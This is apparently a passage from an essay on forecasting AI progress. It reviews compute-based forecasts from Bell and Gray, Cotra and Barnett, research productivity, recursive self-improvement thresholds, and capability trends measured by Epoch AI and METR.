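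Bell and Gray (1997), in *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, predicted that the computers of 2047 would be at least 100,000 times as powerful as those of 1997, and 10 billion times as powerful if growth continued at 60% a year. The lower figure assumes 60% growth until 2010, following the chip industry's roadmap, and 16% a year after that.

Bell and Gray used an estimate that the brain performs 1,000 trillion operations per second and has 10 terabytes of memory, and said that computers could match both by 2047. An H100 reaches that speed on 16-bit numbers, more than twenty years early, but Del Sozzo and colleagues list its original version with only 80 gigabytes of memory. The forecast therefore looks very cautious for arithmetic and much less so for memory. Bell and Gray also wrote, without giving evidence, that algorithms had improved at the same rate as hardware, which is essentially what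 Barnett claimed 26 years later.

They made only a modest inference from hardware to capability, imagining personal assistants that could recall everything their owners read, heard and saw, a task that depends heavily on storage. They were also frank about Bell's forecasting record. In 1975 he had accurately predicted that a $1 million time-shared computer would sell for $8,000 in 1997, but his forecasts of software milestones, such as speech recognition, had tended to be too optimistic. Their chapter may have been too optimistic as well, since it dates speech-controlled computers to 2001, about a decade before voice assistants became common on phones.

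### Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's objection

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train a transformative AI, meaning one whose effects are comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Her estimates ranged from about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly what a brain performs between birth and adulthood, to about 10⁴¹ FLOP, roughly what all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history. She gave most weight to values in between, which she based largely on how much training a neural network about the size of the brain might need.

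Cotra then assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached a limit. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The resulting median date was about 2050.

Under her assumptions, effective compute grows about 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year after 2025, so a thousandfold increase takes seven or eight years. Growing from her lowest estimate to her highest would take more than 40 years at that pace, but 17 years at tenfold growth a year. Faster growth therefore makes the dates both earlier and closer together.

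Cotra's assumed rate of algorithmic progress now looks much too low. Halving the compute needed every two to three years gives a three- to sixfold gain over five years, whereas 2.7-fold a year, the central estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gives about 140-fold. Cotra chose a slower rate than studies of image classifiers suggested because researchers can measure their progress on an existing benchmark and aim for it directly, which they can't do for a transformative AI that doesn't exist yet. That is still a fair point, but it would have to explain a very large gap. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, partly because she had reduced what the AI would have to be able to do.

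Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use this to predict when engineers will build an AI. He thought the brain's computation was no better a guide, because an AI would use computation differently. He argued that how much an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and that a new method could reduce it by an unknown amount at an unknown time. He cited Moravec's forecast for 2010 as an earlier failure of the same kind.

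Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied that the report's argument didn't depend on AI resembling a brain. He saw the report mainly as a way to set a rough upper limit on the date. If existing methods would probably work with some very large amount of computation, the limit is when developers can afford that amount, and better ideas could only bring the date forward.

This reply supports a weaker claim than a median date of 2050. It also assumes that existing methods would work with enough computation, which is much the same claim that McCarthy rejected when Moravec made it in 1976. Large gains from scaling since 2020 have made this assumption more plausible. But the underestimate of algorithmic progress supports Yudkowsky's complaint that the amount of computation needed keeps changing.

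Barnett's essay for Epoch AI put the probability of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. Two of the essay's figures show that hardware alone can settle little about such a forecast. Barnett assumed that the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A year of brain-equivalent computation would then cost about $80,000, or somewhat more if Barnett was right to doubt the chip speed he had used. That is comparable to a professional's salary. If these estimates are about right, AI could not replace such workers in 2023 because developers lacked software as useful per operation as a brain, not because hardware was too expensive.

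### Why steady progress needs more and more research

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found that the doubling of transistor density described by Moore's law took over 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from research spending and the wages of skilled workers. If the rate of progress is proportional to the number of researchers, a team the size of the one in the early 1970s would need about 36 years for a doubling that now takes two years.

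Even so, chip research gave a high return. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about four doublings, while transistor density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of density.

AI algorithms seem to give a lower return. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of the AI evaluation group METR, estimates this return by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. It cites estimates that the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. It therefore assumes that effort triples each year, the same rate as efficiency, so each doubling of effort brings one doubling of efficiency.

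No company can keep tripling its research staff every year, because after six years the staff would be 729 times larger. If the return stays at one and research effort grows only 1.5-fold a year, algorithmic progress should eventually slow to 1.5-fold a year too. Research effort might grow that slowly if, for example, budgets for experiments stopped growing and only cheaper hardware allowed more research. The 8.5-year case could therefore result from slower growth in research effort as well as from the need for larger models.

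*GATE* builds this into its forecasts. In its model, better hardware and algorithms come from investment in research, and rapid expansion of computing capacity carries extra costs. However, Yudkowsky's objection also applies to the model's next step, which converts effective compute into the share of human tasks that AI can perform, an approach inspired by the work of Moravec and Cotra.

### If AI does the research

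AI could remove the limit on the number of researchers by doing the research itself. Better algorithms would produce more capable AI, which would find still better algorithms. But new ideas would keep getting harder to find, so progress would speed up only if AI added research effort faster than that difficulty grew.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* turns this into a condition for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress speeds up without additional people or training compute:

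return to research × gain in research effort per point of capability × points of capability per gain in efficiency > 1

It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a common scale using a method developed by Ho and colleagues. If the return to research is one and an e-fold (2.7-fold) gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points, research effort must rise by about 15% for each additional point.

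The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of the productivity gain per point so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which had not been clearly shown to make engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably even further below the threshold.

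But the conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The calculation uses threefold a year, while Epoch AI's best guess, which the paper also lists, is tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold a year while research effort only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7.5%, below the 9% estimate. The threshold would drop below that estimate once efficiency grew more than about sevenfold a year. Research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, which would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

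Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution is rising. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. The gain in research effort per point may therefore be higher now than its average since early 2025.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees progress accelerate. If companies adopt one another's improvements, the industry as a whole can become self-amplifying even when no single company is. A forecaster who looks only at the growth rate, or only at one company, could therefore miss when self-amplification begins.

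### Why scarce computation could limit the feedback

Researchers need computation to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers who share 100,000 chips. If AI adds the equivalent of 9,000 more researchers, each has 10 chips instead of 100. They may choose better experiments, but they can't run ten times as many of the same size.

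How much this matters depends on whether better judgement can replace experiments, and the available data are inconclusive. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they help, as the transformer did. In that case, automated researchers could accumulate methods that nobody yet has enough computation to use.

Uneven progress is another limit. Suppose two processes each use half the computation in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that process's computation to zero, the run still needs half as much computation as before, and progress then stops until somebody improves the other process. The paper calls such an episode a growth spurt. It predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster. But the room for improvement there is sometimes small. For example, a program that already uses 50% of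 a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. According to the paper, a narrow acceleration of this kind is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would raise scores in mathematics and programming first, and the wider economy could change much more slowly, especially where progress needs data that developers don't have.

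Forecasters in a METR pilot study in August 2025 thought a large acceleration was possible but unlikely. Experts gave a median probability of 20% that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a higher probability, 60%, to a different event, the arrival by the end of 2028 of an AI that could build its own successor. Such an AI might not make progress faster. Both forecasts also predate some of the evidence above.

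### Trends in capability itself

Forecasters can also extrapolate capability directly, without estimating how much computation it requires. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Models that don't reason at length before answering improved by 6 points a year. A change of method can therefore more than double the rate of improvement, and a forecast extrapolated from the older kind of model would have been much too low.

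METR's time horizon is the length of tasks, measured by how long they take a skilled human, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019. By May, METR had estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, but it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

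A month of work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings from 16 hours, which would take ten months at the faster rate and 22 at the slower one. Even the slower rate gives a date around the start of 2028, a year earlier than the 2029 date that *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives assuming no slowdown. But METR hasn't reliably measured time horizons in this range, so the calculation mainly shows how much the forecast date depends on where the trend line starts.

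Epoch AI's index and time horizons describe the same progress on different scales, so the index rises linearly while time horizons grow exponentially. Neither trend shows whether progress is speeding up in any sense that matters to an employer. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two that ranked highest on its index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

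Input trends help explain the capability trend and show what could interrupt it. If an e-fold increase in effective compute adds 6.5 points to Epoch AI's index, 11-fold growth a year should add about 16 points, close to the 14 observed. The agreement may be partly luck. Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute would account for 10.5 of the 14 points, leaving only 1.7-fold a year for algorithmic progress. It's hard to tell which breakdown is wrong because there is little good data on the training compute of models since 2024.

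The main advantage of forecasting from inputs is that a forecaster can change one assumption at a time, whereas a line through past scores only projects the present trend, a gain of 56 points over four years. With the same conversion, the four-year gain would be 39 points (about 10 a year) if spending stopped growing, and 21 points (about 5 a year) if algorithmic progress also slowed to 1.5-fold.
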